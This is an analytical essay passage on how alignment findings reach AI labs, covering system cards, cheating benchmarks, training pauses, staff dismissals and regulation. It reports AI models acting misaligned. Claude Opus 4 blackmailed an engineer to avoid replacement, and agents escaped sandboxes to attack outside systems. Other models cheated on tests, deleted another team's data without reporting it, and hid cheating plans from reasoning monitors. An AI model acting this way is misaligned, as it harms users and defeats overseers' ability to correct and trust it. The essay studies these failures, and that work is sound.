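Labs publish many of their test results in system cards, long reports that accompany new models and grew out of the shorter model cards. OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 described how an outside group had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Anthropic went further in May 2025 with a full alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked for a fictional company and learned from emails that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when it had read that its replacement shared its values.

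Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a long chapter on loss of control, starting on page 63. It includes an alignment assessment, part of which covers cheating and overreach. Elsewhere, the report covers whether the model recognised that it was being tested or underperformed on purpose. Alignment researchers worried about both possibilities for years before labs had models capable of either.

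A test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly an incident can now lead to an evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Less than 11 weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from testing GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour before the model's public release.

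AISI, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Petri, a research tool that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had released in 2025. One language model simulates the computers and networks in a cybersecurity exercise, so the model under test can attempt an attack without touching a real system. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block such activity, to see what GPT-6 Astra would attempt without them. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the model made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models had.

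A test in a system card is evidence of adoption, but it doesn't commit the lab to improving, and the lab can publish a bad result and release the model anyway. In late 2026, Vincent Cheng pointed out on LessWrong (*Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) that Anthropic's public roadmap of safety goals had no goal for alignment, although the company does a great deal of alignment research.

### Why these findings travelled faster

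Several alignment ideas needed five years or less to reach a product or a lab's official documents, far less than Wolf's estimate for middleware.

| Idea | Published | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human comparisons | 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 |
| Training on written principles | 2022 | Claude, 2023 |
| AI control, or limiting the harm a misaligned model could do | 2023 | A section of Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 |
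| Petri | 2025 | AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |

The table lists only findings that were adopted, so it can't show how long a typical finding takes to reach training or testing, or how many never do. Still, it would be hard to fill a similar table with findings from computer ethics.

The most obvious reason is that many alignment researchers work at the companies that build the models. Christiano and Leike helped write both the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI between the two, and later joined Anthropic, which Amodei had helped found. Like Wolf's software researchers, they took their ideas with them, and they hardly had to leave a small group of companies to do it.

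Their results also came in a form engineers could use. A reward model is a program that produces a number engineers can put directly into training. That number may measure the wrong thing, as it did with the robot hand, but corporate ethics staff seldom had a comparable measure to offer.

The commercial incentive was probably at least as important. A model that follows instructions is easier to sell than one that ignores them, and businesses want a chatbot that keeps to their rules even when a customer tries to get around them. Unlike most corporate ethics staff, the InstructGPT team could point out that users preferred the product.

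### Do only profitable findings get through?

Learning from human feedback may have succeeded because it improved the product. If so, its history is weak evidence of whether labs would adopt findings that make a model slower, more expensive or less pleasing. Some alignment researchers regret its success because it helped make ChatGPT popular and so intensified competition between labs. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that the work had still been worthwhile, partly because it is hard to make progress on more difficult alignment problems before basic solutions are in place.

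In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered how much reason the companies had to pursue each subject. They identified three neglected subjects that companies seemed unlikely to take up: the safety of groups of AI systems, designing systems to be safe from the start, and deliberately training models to misbehave so that researchers can study them.

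The forecast about the third subject now looks wrong. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it, and three did. No customer would pay for a model with a hidden objective, so labs evidently do some research that has no immediate use in a product. However, Delaney and colleagues counted what companies published, which may differ from what the companies use in training.

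Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues (2024) raised a related problem with safety tests in *Safetywashing*. They define safetywashing as presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. To see which safety tests allowed this, they combined dozens of language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. They then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

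The calculation is simple enough to do by hand for five invented models.

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on a truthfulness test | Rank on a cheating test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

For each test, subtract one rank from the other, square the differences and add them up. The total is 2 for truthfulness and 14 for cheating. The rank correlation for n models is then

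1 − 6 × total / (n × (n² − 1))

which gives 0.9 for truthfulness and 0.3 for cheating. A lab could expect to do better on this truthfulness test just by training a more capable model. The cheating test would tell its customers much more about safety work.

Ren and colleagues found that scores on a popular truthfulness test and a test of moral judgement both had correlations of around 0.8 with capability. Scores on tests of social bias correlated with it much more weakly. More capable models were generally more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. They want researchers to report these correlations and to concentrate on problems that greater capability won't solve.

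This is useful advice, but a high correlation doesn't make a safety property unimportant. A patient who asks a chatbot about a dose needs a true answer, whether it comes from alignment research or from a bigger model. A high correlation also doesn't prove that safety research achieved nothing. The labs with the most capable models also tend to have large safety teams and plenty of human feedback, so capability and safety work could rise together. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a test is good, since a test that assigned scores at random would also have a low correlation.

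The study also did not measure what labs are willing to adopt. A company that fears bad publicity may value resistance to misuse even if it is unrelated to capability, and a lab may ignore a good test because fixing the problems it reveals would cost too much.

Research from outside the labs offers mixed evidence for the objection. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published in 2023, trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Meta used it for its Llama 3 models the following year. The method simplified a profitable kind of training, so its quick adoption fits the objection. AI control fits less well. Redwood Research, a non-profit, developed it to help developers safely use a model that might be working against them. Google's report now has a section on it, although a company running thousands of agents has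 its own reasons to monitor them.

No study seems to have systematically counted the outside findings that labs use. Researchers could apply the Impact Project's method to the safeguards in a recent model and ask lab staff which published methods they had tried and dropped.

### Google's rule about written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Someone who reads it can sometimes catch a model planning to cheat, for example by editing a test so that faulty code passes. If developers penalise a model whenever it writes down such a plan, it can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning the plan.

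OpenAI argued in 2025 that labs should avoid putting this kind of pressure on written reasoning. The Cognitive Revolution soon discussed this argument in *Scaling "Thinking"*, an interview with Jack Rae, a technical lead for Google's Gemini models. In July 2025, researchers from several labs, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, joined a public appeal to keep models' reasoning readable.

Google follows this norm. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) explain the policy using the example of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. The run was small and was not part of any production model, according to the passage from Google's report that Cheng quotes.

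| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to cheating in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of cheating in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose there were 100 cheats at the beginning and the signs of cheating rose in proportion to the number of cheats. There would be 126 cheats at the end. Those the model didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would fall only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would conclude that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by about a quarter.

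In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheating at about the same rate. This makes it fairly likely that the penalty caused the silence in the other run. It is weaker evidence about why cheating became more common, which can happen in this type of training anyway. Two small runs are also limited evidence for a general rule, although the result is consistent with OpenAI's earlier warning.

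Here a research norm did reach training practice at another company. The norm is easy to follow, since Google only has to forgo a penalty that would hide the evidence it wants. The accident suggests that somebody still has to check the training code. Reasoning may also be misleading even when training does not penalize it. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

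### Why cheating rates differ so much

Models from different labs cheat at different rates, which may be a sign that alignment research has spread unevenly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

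| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences between scores in the table mean little. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal gives the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

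Gray Swan pays for these tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties are no reason to dismiss the results, but a ranking with OpenAI at the top would be more persuasive if a group without such ties reproduced it.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in mid-2026. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. A model's behaviour can also change drastically with its setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six frontier models, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted,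 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

Cheating by models is also difficult to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that both people and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting it, so it plants loopholes whose use a program can detect automatically. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that its cheating figures reflect what its software detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

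Even a perfect cheating test would not measure how much alignment research a lab has adopted. Cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, although the same company trained them and its researchers presumably read the same papers. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, possibly because of a new alignment method, better training tasks with fewer loopholes, or greater skill at solving problems honestly. A lab could also adopt a method that doesn't work, or get a good score by training on tasks that resemble Gray Swan's. The ranking also depends on the hazard, as Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read.

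A direct measure would require knowing which methods went into each model and training the same model with and without one of them. Outsiders can't do this with a frontier model. Google made this kind of comparison in two small runs, one with a penalty on the reasoning and one without, and only a lab can do it at full scale.

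## When safety findings conflict with a lab's plans

Google gives up very little by leaving a model's written reasoning alone. A lab gives up more when it acts on a finding that its new model misleads users, or that it can't contain the model, because it may have to postpone a product or stop training. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in the second half of 2026. That year, OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, and Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind.

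### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The evaluations covered whether the model kept to what users had authorised and how it reported its own actions.

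Suppose a clinic asks an agent to delete duplicate appointments. A model with both faults might also delete old patient records to save space and report that it had removed only the duplicates. The clinic would have no reason to look for the missing records until somebody needed one.

OpenAI could check whether the new model was any worse than the older one, which seems to have given it a minimum standard that ethics staff at other companies often lacked. This standard is practical but lenient, because a lab that follows it can keep releasing models as deceptive as the last.

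With this decision, OpenAI gave up a product launch and whatever it had spent on finishing the model. The choice would have been harder if OpenAI had had nothing else to sell, but it could keep selling the older version. By early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's ranking. The tests changed a decision, which few corporate ethics reviewers have managed to do, and the resulting delay was fairly short.

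### Two pauses in OpenAI's training

OpenAI also stopped some of its training twice. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests, and the company wanted to restrict what its research models could connect to. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

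The next pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. At the time, however, the Associated Press reported in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI decided to pause a few hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had done unexpected things on federal government websites that summer. OpenAI may have paused on the 20th and told the public on the 25th. If so, bad publicity is a better explanation for when OpenAI announced the pause than for why it paused.

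OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that labs should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called that standard aspirational, and it resumed training three days later. A regulator decides whether a nuclear plant's safety case is good enough, whereas OpenAI made that judgement itself while wanting to resume training.

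The eleven days probably matter less than the changes OpenAI made, which will still be in place for the next model if OpenAI keeps them. By November it was training frontier models in an environment without internet access, and its monitoring automatically stopped a job if a model got online anyway. Staff could also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

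### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed training without a comparable emergency. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to copy it. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

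*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists other measures that came with the delay. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the months before. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited internal use of one model until it could test that model further.

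Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, which is one reason to expect a small effect. Amodei wrote that they would make up some of the lost time, "but far from all" of it.

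Both assessments can be right. A delay can set a company back weeks against its rivals while giving the world only a few more days before somebody builds a dangerous model. The public has more reason to care about the days, so the delay should be judged mainly by what Anthropic does with it. If 100 engineers make the weights much harder to steal, that will matter more than a few extra days.

Some observers doubted that the delay was real. In the LessWrong comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. Evaluators inside the company could answer the question more reliably by comparing how it planned in November to use its computers with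 how it actually used them.

Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though the rise may have had other causes.

### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

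Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power and that the company repeatedly refused its requests (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, 2024). OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

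The promise would have been hard to enforce as worded even if the team had survived. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so if its total later grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%. The promise also had no yearly schedule, so a manager who gave the team almost nothing in the first year could say that most of the computing power would come in the fourth. A promise of a stated number of processor hours every quarter would have been much easier to check.

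### Who safety staff report to

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Jain took over in the interim. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead.

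Like ethicists on a product team, safety researchers may now hear about a model earlier, but their boss is also responsible for speeding up research. The arrangement evidently left them some influence over releases, because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than three months later.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent it. OpenAI flatly denied this, saying that the team still existed and that the people leading research on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

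The two sides agree on a good deal. OpenAI had given responsibility for particular dangers to senior staff in existing teams, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Whether that counts as disbanding a team is partly a question of wording. It matters more whether somebody still considers the dangers together, since a model that is moderately good at both hacking and biology may be more dangerous than a specialist in either field realises. OpenAI says Jain does this, while also running the rest of safety.

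### Three dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the researchers' own account, which they sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

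Korbak said he lost his job over how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to it was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' behaviour open to monitoring. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

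The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and both accounts may be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule because he thinks an outside investigator needs the information, and a company can enforce the rule more strictly against someone whose work has become inconvenient. OpenAI's case would be more convincing if it published the rule and described in general terms what the researchers had shared.

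California's 2025 law on frontier AI may not have helped them. It protects employees who assess or manage serious risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the authority to deal with it, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR. The researchers also feared that the dismissals had discouraged others at OpenAI from disagreeing openly. If so, the company may learn about some problems later than it otherwise would, even if its reasons for the dismissals were sound.

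### Whether safety researchers should leave

The day before OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), which urged safety-minded staff to quit. Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind current AI models.

In February, researchers who built safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week of each other (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there and was not resigning, replied that Coxon was right and put the risk above 10% within ten years (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). Since both thought the danger was serious, their different choices suggest that the decision to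 leave depends less on how large someone thinks the risk is than on what they think an insider can do about it.

The case for leaving begins with what a lab gains from its safety staff. Learning from human feedback started as alignment research and helped make ChatGPT a success. Respected researchers also help a lab hire others and reassure the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is some evidence that labs respond to people's reasons for choosing an employer, and if so, they should also respond to reasons for leaving.

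The best argument for staying is that employees have access to models before release. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, so outsiders could have tested it only with OpenAI's permission, while OpenAI's own staff could test it before the planned launch. A researcher who resigns may also be replaced by someone who cares less about safety, and she can use the threat of resignation only once. If every worried employee at OpenAI had left in August, the tests might have gone to people less willing to fail the model.

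Staying is also risky, because a researcher with valuable shares may keep finding reasons to think her influence is about to grow. She can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave, such as the lab releasing a system that failed her tests, and telling a friend outside the company what she decided.

The argument from access therefore applies mainly to people whose results can delay a release or who deal with outside evaluators. It is much weaker for someone whose research mainly makes models more useful. It would also weaken if labs gave outside evaluators the same access as employees, because researchers could then inspect an unreleased model without working for its developer. Anthropic committed to this in September and has begun working with such evaluators. Korbak's dismissal is a warning that the arrangement can still put employees who talk to the evaluators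 at risk.

It is hard to tell whether resignations change what labs do. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first essay calling for slower progress, within days of Coxon's departure, and Trent calls the timing "not subtle". But Amodei gave two other reasons, the growing use of AI to build better AI and the attack on Hugging Face. A few days is also little time to change a company's policy.

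### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy divided models into levels of danger and set out the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised that if its models became more capable faster than it could build the safeguards, it would stop training more powerful ones until it caught up.

The February 2026 revision removed that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it puts many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. It promised regular reports on its models' risks and a public roadmap of safety goals, in which Vincent Cheng later found no goal for alignment. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and that it could not reach the highest level of security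 without government help.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, LessWrong user RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on the argument. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful lab builds powerful AI quickly, and 60% if a rival does. If the careful lab stops alone, the chance falls from 80% to 60%.

That calculation leaves out two possibilities, and both favour stopping. Other labs might follow. If a general slowdown would raise the chance of success to 95% (an invented figure), and the probability that others follow is q, stopping is the better choice when

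95q + 60(1 − q) > 80

which means that q must be more than about 57%. The careful lab might also lose the race. If a rival has an even chance of getting there first anyway, carrying on gives only 70%, and stopping becomes the better choice once q is above about 29%. Nobody knows any of these numbers, but they show what the disagreement is about. Someone who thinks that other labs or governments would respond to a pause should be much readier to recommend one than someone who expects them to race ahead.

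Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not expect this to happen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop if particular safeguards were missing. That condition did not depend on the chief executive's general outlook, so it might have forced the company to choose between breaking its word and falling behind.

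Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed a model, so it was still willing to give up time. A lab may also change its framework to strengthen it. After a model escaped, OpenAI said in August that its rules were out of date and began rewriting them. But a lab that is free to strengthen its rules after an accident can also relax them when a competitor catches up. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

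### What frameworks, boards and law can compel

Labs have to answer to a few bodies besides their own executives.

| Source of authority | What it can compel | What it leaves to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own safety framework | Staff must run the tests and reviews it lists | Executives can revise it |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | It can halt a release | Its members decide whether to use that power |
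| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | It elects most of the board, which can replace the chief executive | Ordinary decisions about training and release |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Large developers must publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Most of what the framework requires, including when to pause |
| The EU's AI Act | Developers must assess and reduce serious risks; the European Commission can restrict or recall a model | Most of the methods |

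OpenAI's committee looks the strongest of the internal checks. Zico Kolter, the co-founder of Gray Swan, chairs it. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, they secured the committee's power to halt releases. They also required the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety questions. Still, directors can persuade themselves that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals, much the same reasoning that led Anthropic to drop its promise.

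The California law makes a voluntary document partly binding, because a company that ignores its published framework can face a penalty. But the maximum is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Its powers apply to models offered in the EU, so they are better suited to stopping a release than a training run in Texas.

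OpenAI keeps its legal duties somewhat apart from its own rules. In May 2026 it published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with the California and European laws. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its own approach and may define a catastrophe differently. OpenAI (2026) says its internal practices sometimes go further than the law requires. These extra practices are good for safety while they remain in place, but OpenAI can drop them more easily than the ones required by law.

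Most of the restraint in 2026 was therefore voluntary. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures that way, and he wants legislation to make similar ones compulsory for every lab. His proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license, and a ban on training or releasing models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Licensing testers has a better chance of working than Texas's attempt to license engineers, because a lab that needed the testers' approval could not simply hire someone without a licence.

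In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also asks governments to enact safety and security requirements and to help slow frontier AI development when safety falls behind. It plans to build voluntary standards with other labs "with or without government support". These standards could be useful soon, but labs would be free to abandon them.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, should have much less say in the pace of AI development. He accepts that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A slower race could protect that lead. This is a good reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, but it does not make the proposals wrong, because a rule that every lab must follow would restrain Anthropic too.

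One of Amodei's proposals gives a rough idea of how much difference a law could make. He wants legislation to require a lab to wait at least 60 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to research more capable ones, so that evaluators have time to find out whether the model can be trusted with the work. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days, and its competitors do not have to wait.
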